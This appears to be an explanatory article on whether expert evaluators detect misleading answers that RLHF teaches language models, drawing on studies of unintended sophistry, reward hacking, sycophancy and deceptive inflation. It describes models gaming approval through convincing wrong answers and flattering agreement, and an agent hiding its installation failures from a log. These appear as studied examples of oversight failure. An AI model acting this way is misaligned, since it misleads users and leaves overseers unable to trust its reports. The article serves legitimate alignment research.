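# Whether expert evaluators detect misleading answers that language models learn from human approval

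## Human approval, correctness and the kinds of expertise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it when they cannot write a rule that defines a good answer but can find people who recognise good answers. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, even if those answers are incorrect. It might therefore make a model's mistakes harder to notice, and it is unclear whether expert evaluators would still notice them.

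Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe a case from programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A language model wrote a program for a set problem, and an experienced Python programmer had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The programmer could run it on any input, and wrote four tests. The program passed all four, so the programmer marked it correct with 100% confidence, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the problem's full test suite. An earlier version of the model, from before it was trained on human approval, had written a program that was somewhat less correct but much easier to catch. That program passed none of the full tests, and it failed the first test that an evaluator tried.

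### Training on approval

RLHF normally begins with a model that developers have already tuned to answer questions. There are then three steps.

1. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, or show a single answer and record a rating.
2. They train a reward model on these records. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs one number for any answer, and training pushes the number up for the kinds of answer that people chose.
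3. They have the language model write many new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

People take part only in the first step. Having them judge every answer the model writes during optimisation would be too slow and expensive, so the reward model scores those answers instead.

Preferring an answer is also a weaker judgement than calling it correct. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. Both may be wrong, and the labeller may have picked the clearer one.

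RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer method used alongside it for subjects such as mathematics, where software can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. Models also now make some of the judgements that human labellers used to make. However, automatic checking removes the problem only if the check is thorough. The misleading program above came from a model whose reward depended on passing two simple tests.

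### Three rewards and the gaps between them

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores that one answer can receive.

- Correctness, written $R^{*}$, is what the developers actually want.
- Human judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a real evaluator, typically one person with limited time.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic stand-in that the model optimises against. In ordinary RLHF this is the reward model's score.

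A study needs an answer key to decide what is correct, and people make that key. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test in its suite, which had about 34 tests per problem on average. For reading questions, they used the key from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. That key is a majority vote among question writers and crowd workers who read the whole text without a time limit. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers, the new majority matched the key 93.5% of the time. That is good enough for most purposes, but a small share of the answers marked wrong may be arguable.

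Human evaluators misjudge correctness because they take shortcuts. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. These programmers would miss a fault that appears only with a very large number. Earlier research that the paper cites found that people approved flawed prose answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

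The training reward can also differ from human judgement, because a reward model learns from a limited sample of people's choices and picks up coincidences in that sample along with the general pattern. Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because they happen to raise the score, although a person would immediately reject such an answer.

Both kinds of fault widen the gap between the training reward and correctness. Lambert calls the usual result over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

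For programming, Wen and colleagues found that their two-test training reward, a stand-in for evaluators' approval, correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. True correctness correlated with those verdicts less closely, at 0.49. The verdicts of two evaluators judging the same program correlated at 0.63.

A weakness in the training reward is dangerous when the evaluator shares it. If the reward model scores rare tokens too highly and people do not, the fault is easy to spot. But if both score a confident tone too highly, training can increase reward and human approval without improving the answers.

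### Counting the mistakes that get through

The false positive rate is the measure most directly relevant to this danger. It is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as correct. If a model gives 100 wrong answers and an evaluator accepts 40 of them, the false positive rate is 40%.

Two other measures are easy to confuse with it. The approval rate is the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts, right or wrong. The overall error rate is the share of all answers that the evaluator misjudges, including right answers that the evaluator rejects. The invented figures below show how the three measures can change separately. In every row, the evaluator judges 200 answers and accepts 90% of the right ones.

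| Situation | Right answers (accepted) | Wrong answers (accepted) | Approval rate | Overall error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 (90) | 100 (40) | 65% | 25% | 40% |
| After training, model more accurate | 150 (135) | 50 (20) | 77.5% | 17.5% | 40% |
| After training, wrong answers more convincing | 100 (90) | 100 (60) | 75% | 35% | 60% |

Approval rises by a similar amount in both of the "after" rows. A developer who watched only approval would take either one for progress.

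The false positive rate has a blind spot of its own. An evaluator who rejects everything scores a perfect 0%, so a low rate means little unless the same person also accepts most of the right answers. There is a problem of comparison as well, because a model may answer different questions wrongly after training. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after. They counted an answer as accepted when the evaluator's stated confidence in it was above 50%. (Their printed formulas for the two error measures use the symbol for the training reward where the human verdict is plainly meant.)

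### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry) for the pattern in the table's last row, in which a model becomes better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although its developers did not intend this. The term applies only when the rewards, training data and prompts are ordinary and real people are misled. A boat-racing program that circles to hit the same target for points is reward hacking but not U-Sophistry, because people watching the screen can see what it is doing.

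Intended sophistry is misleading behaviour that researchers induce in a model to study it. They may instruct the model to deceive, train it on examples of sabotaged code, or give it a reward with a known loophole. "Intended" refers to the researchers' purpose and does not imply that the model has intentions.

Intended sophistry is much easier to produce, and much of the evidence about human evaluators comes from it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a setup called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, wrong half of the time, and a person judges it. They describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, reasoning that if raters cannot tell true from false, training will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. That reasoning is sound, but it does not address whether an adviser told to defend a wrong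 answer may make different mistakes from a model whose training has unintentionally led it to give persuasive wrong answers. This difference may matter, because Wen and colleagues found that a method for detecting deliberately sabotaged programs did little better than guessing on their own model's errors.

### What "expert" can mean

It is natural to hope that better evaluators would solve the problem. But researchers use the word "expert" for people with quite different advantages.

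Expertise usually means mastery of a subject. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) follows the psychologist Anders Ericsson in defining it as special skill or knowledge that a person gains through experience and instruction. An expert in this sense can check an answer's content against what they already know. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in which a novice may judge an answer by its tone or length, while a clinician looks at whether it gets the urgency of the case right. They work with Forum AI, which builds automated evaluators from expert panels, so they have an interest in the value of experts. Even so, they call subject knowledge "necessary but not sufficient" and screen candidates separately for the ability to notice a hidden assumption in an answer that looks adequate.

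That ability comes closer to practice at judging, but practice does not automatically help. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They added that a feeling of being right is not a reliable sign of accuracy. An evaluator who never finds out which of the approved answers were wrong has had little chance to learn.

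Familiarity with language models can be enough for a narrow task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to tell AI-written articles from human ones. Their "experts" were five people who often used language models for writing but had no special training. On the first batch, these five caught an average of 92.7% of the AI-written articles, against 56.7% for four people who rarely or never used the models for writing. The second group performed close to chance but still rated its confidence at about 4 out of 5. One of the five experts, who had caught at least 86.7% in each of the first three batches, caught only 16.7% when the articles came from a newer model. Judging the articles required no specialist knowledge, and recognising a model's style is different from finding its errors.

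General reasoning ability may also help people detect AI errors. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) gave 780 employed adults in Türkiye 24 workplace decisions that came with AI recommendations and were designed to require little job knowledge. Scores on a short reasoning test correlated moderately (0.417) with success at detecting the AI's errors, accounting for about 17% of the variation between people. How often people used AI had almost no relation to their overall performance on the decisions, which fits poorly with the idea that familiarity with AI generally protects people from its errors.

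Evaluators also differ in time, tools and access to the evidence, which depend on the situation rather than the person. Pang and colleagues gave crowd workers 45 seconds for each reading question, with the text on screen for 40 of those seconds. On 49.9% of the questions in the final set, most of these workers failed to choose the right answer. Readers from the same online marketplace, with no time limit, supplied most of the votes used to set the answer key. In the study by Michael and colleagues, "experts" differed from "non-expert" judges only in being able to read the story under discussion. The same 19 people filled both roles, and most of them had experience of competitive debating.

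Reports often do not distinguish between these advantages. *SPHERE* (2025), a standard card for describing evaluations of human–AI systems, has a single yes-or-no entry for whether the human evaluators were domain experts or had "equivalent expertise". Wen and colleagues call their evaluators experts, and the label covers several qualifications. The readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students by their own account. The programmers were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. After everyone had completed a practice phase, the researchers dropped 10 of 45 readers, chiefly for low accuracy or for agreeing blindly with the model, and 10 of 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness. The rest worked under time limits of three or ten minutes. If such evaluators miss an error, they may have lacked knowledge or time, and the label "expert"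 does not help to determine which.

### Three separate questions

To test whether approval training produces misleading answers, researchers need the same kind of evaluator to judge a model's answers before and after training. If training has this effect, the false positive rate should rise because of the training method itself, not because of a fault in how the researchers applied it.

To test whether experts miss fewer wrong answers than other people, researchers can compare the two groups on the same answers. The answers need not come from a model trained with RLHF.

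Experts resist the effect of the model's training if it raises their false positive rate less than it raises non-experts'. Suppose that non-experts accept 50 of 100 wrong answers before training and 70 after it. If experts go from 20 to 40, they are better judges both times, but their count has also risen by 20. If they go from 20 to 25, they have some resistance. The choice of scale matters, because going from 20 to 40 is a 100% increase, while going from 50 to 70 is a 40% increase. On either scale, the comparison requires rates for both experts and non-experts, before and after training. Wen and colleagues have both rates for only one group on each task, and they list the lack of evaluators with varying capability as a limitation of their study.

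Missing fewer errors overall does not show that evaluators are better at resisting errors stated confidently. Mizrak and colleagues found that stronger reasoners caught more of the AI's mistakes. They also expected people who performed better overall to be less swayed by wrong advice given with high confidence, but they found no evidence of this, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The test was weak because the confident and hesitant advice appeared in different scenarios, and the researchers had written the errors into those scenarios themselves.

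## How approval training selects errors that people miss, and what expertise changes

A small mathematical model shows how RLHF can raise the false positive rate even if nobody intends it to. It also shows how experts could catch more errors than non-experts at every stage and still see their false positive rate rise by as much.

### Training as reweighting

The last step of RLHF makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without any restraint, the model would end up giving the single highest-scoring answer every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training tries to maximise

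$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward. The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

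The model that does best on this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the result by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty for departing from the reference model is small, and $\pi^*$ favors high-reward answers more strongly.

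Now suppose that an evaluator approves answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$. Let the reward be the logarithm of that probability and set $\beta = 1$. The exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,a(y)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is now the starting model's average approval rate. Training multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of approval and then rescales. Answers with above-average approval become more common, and the rest become rarer.

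Filtering would have the same effect if we kept drawing answers from the starting model until the evaluator accepted one. In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues give the equivalent derivation for a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With that reward, training amounts to applying Bayes' rule with "this text is inoffensive" as the evidence.

The logarithm and the value of $\beta$ were chosen for convenience. Evaluators usually compare two answers, and the reward model learns scores whose differences predict the evaluators' choices. Under the standard version of that method, if evaluators prefer one answer to another 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), training at $\beta = 1$ triples the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. Common RLHF algorithms optimise related objectives, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026)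 notes, so real training only approximates the formula, which predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Why no intent to deceive is needed

The formula depends only on how often the starting model writes each answer and how often evaluators approve it, not on the model's aims. Suppose a model sometimes writes a sorting program that fails on every list, and sometimes one that fails only on lists with repeated entries. Evaluators who try one short list will reject the program that always fails and will probably approve the other. Training then makes the subtler fault more common, whether or not anything inside the model represents it as a fault.

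Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this process to natural selection. They show that one training step changes the average level of any trait of the answers by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s(y)$ is the amount of the trait in answer $y$ and $\omega(y)$ is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how average traits change from one generation to the next. A trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, even if the reward makes no mention of it.

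In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. They rewarded only correct answers, but the prompts included a suggestion from another person. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time, five of nine training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When the suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent, the model did not learn to follow them. Rewarding only correct answers could therefore still teach the model to follow suggestions if doing so had often led to the correct answer during training.

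Approval training multiplies the probability of each answer, so it cannot produce an answer whose probability in the starting model is zero. This is only mildly reassuring, because language models give some small probability to almost any text, and a rare fault can become common over many training steps. A model that aimed to mislead would produce the same pattern of errors as one shaped by approval alone, so the pattern is not evidence of such an aim.

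### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Half of a model's answers are correct. Of the wrong answers, 80% contain plain errors and 20% contain hidden ones. A lay evaluator and an expert approve the answers at the following rates.

| Illustrative set-up | Share of all answers | Lay evaluator approves | Expert approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Plain error | 40% | 30% | 5% |
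| Hidden error | 10% | 80% | 60% |

Before training, the lay evaluator's false positive rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. The expert's is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%.

Out of 100 answers, the lay evaluator approves 65, of which 45 are correct, 12 have plain errors and 8 have hidden errors. Training works like a filter, so a model trained on lay approval writes answers in these proportions. It is wrong in 20 cases out of 65 (31%), and 8 of those 20 wrong answers have hidden errors.

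The expert approves 53 answers, of which 45 are correct, 2 have plain errors and 6 have hidden errors. A model trained on expert approval is wrong in only 8 of 53 cases (15%), but 6 of those 8 contain hidden errors.

| Illustrative results | Before training | After training on lay approval | After training on expert approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all answers | 50% | 31% | 15% |
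| Hidden errors, share of wrong answers | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| Lay evaluator's false positive rate | 40% | 50% | 68% |
| Expert's false positive rate | 16% | 27% | 46% |
| Errors the lay evaluator misses, share of all answers | 20.0% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| Errors the expert misses, share of all answers | 8.0% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The expert judges more accurately than the lay evaluator in every column, but training on lay approval raises the expert's false positive rate by 11 percentage points and the lay evaluator's by 10. Relative to their starting rates, the expert's increase is far larger.

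Training on expert approval still helps, leaving half as many wrong answers as training on lay approval. But the remaining errors are harder for everyone to notice, and a lay user would miss about two thirds of them.

The last two rows show that the false positive rate can mislead on its own. Training on expert approval nearly triples the expert's rate, from 16% to 46%, yet the expert misses slightly fewer errors in total because the model makes far fewer. The total matters most to someone who uses whatever answers the model gives. For an organisation that relies on expert review to catch rare, costly mistakes, the rate also matters because it measures what share of the model's errors the expert misses.

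A rising false positive rate does not prove that human approval caused it. Suppose developers improve the same starting model without consulting any evaluator, removing three quarters of the plain errors but only a quarter of the hidden ones. The lay evaluator's false positive rate would rise from 40% to 51%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI for physical tasks, reports a similar rise in robotics. An AI judge that examined images accepted 31.1% of one kind of failure, "hovers", before the robot's controller improved and 50.0% of the hovers that remained afterwards, although the improvement had not been optimised against the judge.

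### What decides whether experts lose ground

In the example, training on lay approval raises the share of wrong answers with hidden errors from 20% to 40%. An evaluator's false positive rate rises by that increase multiplied by the gap between their miss rates for hidden and plain errors. The gap is 50 points for the lay evaluator (80 minus 30) and 55 points for the expert (60 minus 5). A fifth of each gives the rises of 10 and 11 points. The expert catches more errors of both kinds, but their gap is wider because their advantage over the lay evaluator is larger for plain errors.

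A more general version follows from a theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For any property $g$ of an answer, they show that training changes its average level by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right).$$

A property that an answer either has or lacks becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers without it. With the reward in the worked example, that weight is the chance of approval.

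Applied to wrong answers alone, the theorem gives the increase in an expert's false positive rate after training on lay approval:

$$\Delta \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{expert}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_{\text{lay}},\, a_{\text{expert}})}{\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{lay}}}.$$

The covariance is calculated across the starting model's wrong answers. In the example it is 0.044, and dividing by 0.40 gives 0.11. So the protection an expert provides depends on how closely the errors that fool experts match those that fool the people who supplied the feedback, which can't be determined from the expert's overall accuracy alone.

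Different numbers lead to quite different conclusions:

- If the expert misses only 10% of hidden errors, training on lay approval takes the expert's false positive rate from 6% to 7%, while the lay evaluator's still goes from 40% to 50%. Training on this expert's approval would leave 6% of answers wrong, and the expert would miss errors in only 0.4% of all answers.
- Suppose that the errors hidden from lay people rely on impressive but misused terminology. An expert might miss only 5% of these and 20% of the others. Training on lay approval would then lower the expert's rate, from 17% to 14%.
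- If $\beta$ falls to 0.5, which makes the training stronger, lay approval leaves only 20% of answers wrong, but the lay evaluator misses 62% of them. Pushing further would eventually leave almost nothing except correct answers, because the lay evaluator approves these most often. If hidden errors won more approval than correct answers did, strong training would fill the model's output with hidden errors.

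The example also assumes that every question allows the same mix of errors. Suppose that 80% of questions allow only plain errors and 20% allow only hidden ones. Training on lay approval still raises the lay evaluator's rate, to 46%, because the model learns to answer more of the plain-error questions correctly. But the model has not become more convincing when it is wrong on any single question. Restricting the comparison, as Wen and colleagues did, to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training would remove this effect, because the rate on those questions would be 46% both times.

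### How a bias in preferences becomes a bias in the model

Shapira and colleagues developed their theorem to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief expressed in the user's prompt. They trace sycophancy in the trained model back to the people who compared the answers. The same reasoning applies to any flaw that evaluators favour.

When a prompt contains a false belief, some answers agree with it and others correct it. Each pair with one answer of each kind has some odds that evaluators will prefer the one that agrees. If the logarithm of these odds is positive on average across pairs, and the reward model's mathematical form fits the evaluators' choices, the learned reward will be higher on average for answers that agree. Light training on this reward will then make the model more sycophantic.

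Training can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth that is outstanding. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log odds of winning are slightly negative, so gentle training would reduce agreement. Strong training can change the result again, because a few answers with extreme rewards come to dominate. There is also little variation for training to amplify if the starting model almost always agrees or almost always corrects.

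To measure how often real reward models favour agreement over correction, the researchers took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

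This is good evidence for the mechanism, since a measurement made beforehand predicted the direction of change. It is weaker evidence about deployed systems, because the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, and their theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues explain that evaluators may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Subject knowledge helps in the second case, but it is less clear that it affects the wish to be kind. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

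### How unstable the judgements can be

The worked example gives each evaluator fixed approval rates, as if every judgement expressed a settled view. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold such views. Wu asked 50 online workers to compare pairs of AI responses and choose the better one. Four times per worker, Wu then presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked for their reasons. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch. The workers raised no explicit objection in 91% of the 200 switched cases. One worker chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" that referred to the planet Venus. After the switch, the worker praised the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate.

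This result is easy to overinterpret. The page showed only one response, so workers had to spot the switch from memory, and 40% of them showed some awareness of it at least once. The switch also came after workers had chosen, so it could not have affected their choices. It may matter more for RLHF that the workers' original choices matched the existing labels in a widely used preference dataset only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would have matched about half.

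Wu also trained reward models on data with a random share of the labels reversed. Reversing about 16% of labels for one model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by less than one percentage point, so a developer tracking accuracy could easily miss the damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart did much more harm than reversing the easiest 30%. This is worrying because a correct answer and one with a well-hidden error are also hard to tell apart.

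Unlike shared blind spots, however, random inconsistency does not by itself favour errors that people miss. If the lay evaluator in the worked example flipped a coin on a fifth of the answers, training on their approval would leave 34% of answers wrong instead of 31%, and hidden errors would make up 35% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. Training would therefore remove fewer errors, but it would also shift the remaining ones less towards hidden errors.

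Averaging many evaluators' judgements removes much of the noise but not the blind spots they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that averaging the scores of a panel of AI judges suppresses mistakes peculiar to one judge, but the scores cannot expose an error that all the judges endorse. A panel of experts with the same training could have the same problem. Wu's workers were not specialists, so the study does not show whether experts' judgements are any steadier.

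### What knowledge can supply

In the worked example's terms, knowledge lowers the miss rate for hidden errors, most simply when the evaluator already knows the answer. A historian who remembers the date of a treaty does not need to consider how confidently a model states a different one.

This protection depends on the remembered answer being correct. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied this problem with AI judges. One model wrote programs, a judge helped to score them, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. One task was to merge intervals of numbers that overlap or touch. A judge that read each program before forming its own view gave high marks to wrong programs in 90 of 96 cases in one run and 93 of 96 in another. When the judge had to solve the task first and compare programs with its own solution, it never gave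 high marks to wrong programs.

On another task, reading durations from text, having the judge solve the problem first made its scoring worse. The judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. People may not behave like these judges, but the same reasoning applies to them. An expert who shares a common misconception in their field will approve answers that repeat it, and training on that expert's approval will make such answers more frequent.

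Knowledge also lets people reject answers they could not have produced themselves. For example, a probability greater than 1 is wrong, and an engine designed to deliver more energy than it takes in will not work. An expert can reject both quickly, without checking the details. But these checks catch only errors that break a rule the expert knows, so they miss wrong numbers that are plausible.

An expert may also know where to look for errors. In Gozel's interval task, the faulty programs joined 1–2 to 3–4, although those intervals do not touch. The tests that guided the search included 1–2 and 2–3, which correct and faulty programs both merge. Testing 1–2 and 3–4 would have exposed the fault. A programmer who knows that such code tends to fail at boundaries might think of that test and find the error easily. The judge's knowledge did not help, because the judge applied the same wrong boundary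 rule as the programs. It found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

### What knowledge cannot supply

An expert may know which test to run but not have time to run it. Experts work faster than novices, so the same deadline may give an expert enough time but not a novice. Still, for every evaluator, some answers are too long to check in the time allowed. If evaluators tend to approve these answers when time runs out, then under the formula, approval training makes them more common.

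Experts also cannot inspect evidence that nobody shows them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish this from a lack of competence. Someone who sees a complete attempt at a mathematical proof may be unable to tell whether it is correct, and a better mathematician would help. In an early experiment that the paper cites, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and the evaluators rewarded it because this looked the same on screen. A professor of robotics would have had the same view, so a second camera would have helped more than expertise.

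Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a theory of what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let $s$ be the full sequence of events and $O(s)$ the part that the evaluator observes. The true value of the events is $G(s)$. The evaluator cannot see $s$, so they form a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which assigns a probability to each sequence $s'$ that might have occurred, and they judge by the expected value:

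$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Ordinary RLHF treats this judgement as though it were about what actually happened. A policy, $\pi$, is a way of behaving that the AI system might learn. Developers want a policy with a high true average value, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, but training favours one with a high apparent average value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}]$.

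The evaluator can be wrong in either direction about a sequence of events:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. With a bar for the average under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

- **Deceptive inflation** occurs when $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator overestimates the results more, and the policy looks better.
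- **Overjustification** occurs when $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underestimates the results less, but the policy has sacrificed real value to make its good work visible.

They assume that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. They then prove that if RLHF selects a policy that looks best but is not truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with a policy that is truly best but does not look best.

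The proof is short. Apparent value minus true value always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the policy that is truly best. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger, which is possible only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

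"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, whether or not the model intends it. In the worked example, if a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, average overestimation is the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved (the last two rows of the results table). Training on lay approval raises that share slightly for the expert, from 8.0% to 8.3%, while the expert's approval of the model rises from 53% to 71%. This counts as deceptive inflation relative to the starting model. The lay evaluator's case does not, because the share falls, even though the lay evaluator's false positive rate rises.

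Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log shows no attempt to install a package, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the clean log to one with a visible error, and training will teach the agent to hide its failures. In simulations, the agent stopped hiding failures at the level of evaluator suspicion that the theory predicted.

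Expertise changes the evaluator's belief $B$, although it gives them no new information about the events. An engineer who knows how easily a program can suppress error messages will trust a clean log less. If an evaluator knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, apparent and true value would be equal on average. But subject expertise does not provide this knowledge of the particular agent.

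Suspicious evaluators can also reward the wrong behavior. In a companion example, a successful installation normally prints no message. An evaluator who assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation will reward the agent for printing a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. This is called overjustification, and an expert who has learned to distrust missing output could cause it.

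More feedback from evaluators who see the same information does not always help. In the hidden-errors example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Developers therefore cannot learn from evaluators' choices how much they would object to that command after a success. Lang and colleagues show that this gap remains even if developers know the evaluators' beliefs exactly and collect unlimited comparisons.

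## An experiment with skilled readers and programmers

Training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but whether it does in practice depends on which errors a model makes and which of them people overlook. Wen and colleagues tested this by training language models on stand-ins for human approval, then paying people to judge answers from before and after the training. The human part of the study took about 150 hours.

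### Tasks and models

For the reading task, the researchers took questions from QuALITY, where each question about a long passage has four possible answers. They kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had voted the best distractor. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it. The evaluator saw the passage, the question and the argument, then decided which answer was right.

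The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model wrote a Python program, and the evaluator had to decide whether it worked.

Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). LLaMA-2-7B answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. Wen's team first tuned the reading model on 531 examples of answers and arguments from the consultancy and debate study by Michael and colleagues, and the programming model on 2,148 reference solutions. These tuned versions are the "initial" models. The team then trained them further with proximal policy optimisation, a common RLHF algorithm.

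### Three stand-ins for approval

The reading model went through this further training twice, from the same starting point but with different rewards.

The task-specific reward came from a reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on QuALITY answers and arguments. Khan and colleagues collected these verdicts for a 2024 study of debate between AI systems, and told the judges to do their best without a time limit. The general reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. Developers widely use Chatbot Arena to rank their models, so the general reward is the closest of the three to ordinary industry practice.

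For programming, the researchers could not find enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used the two-test reward mentioned earlier. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the problem's suite and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the initial model's programs passed it. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other.

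Still, no human judgement entered the programming model's training directly, so a sceptic could describe that part of the study as training on a weak automatic check. The correlation does not fully answer this objection. It shows that the check and the evaluators tended to approve the same programs, but only the human evaluation could show whether the evaluators would miss the same faults as the check once training had begun to exploit it.

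### The evaluators and their working conditions

Wen and colleagues kept 35 readers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and 10 programmers after a practice phase of ten answers each. They were competent, screened and paid to be accurate, which probably isn't true of most people who rate chatbot answers.

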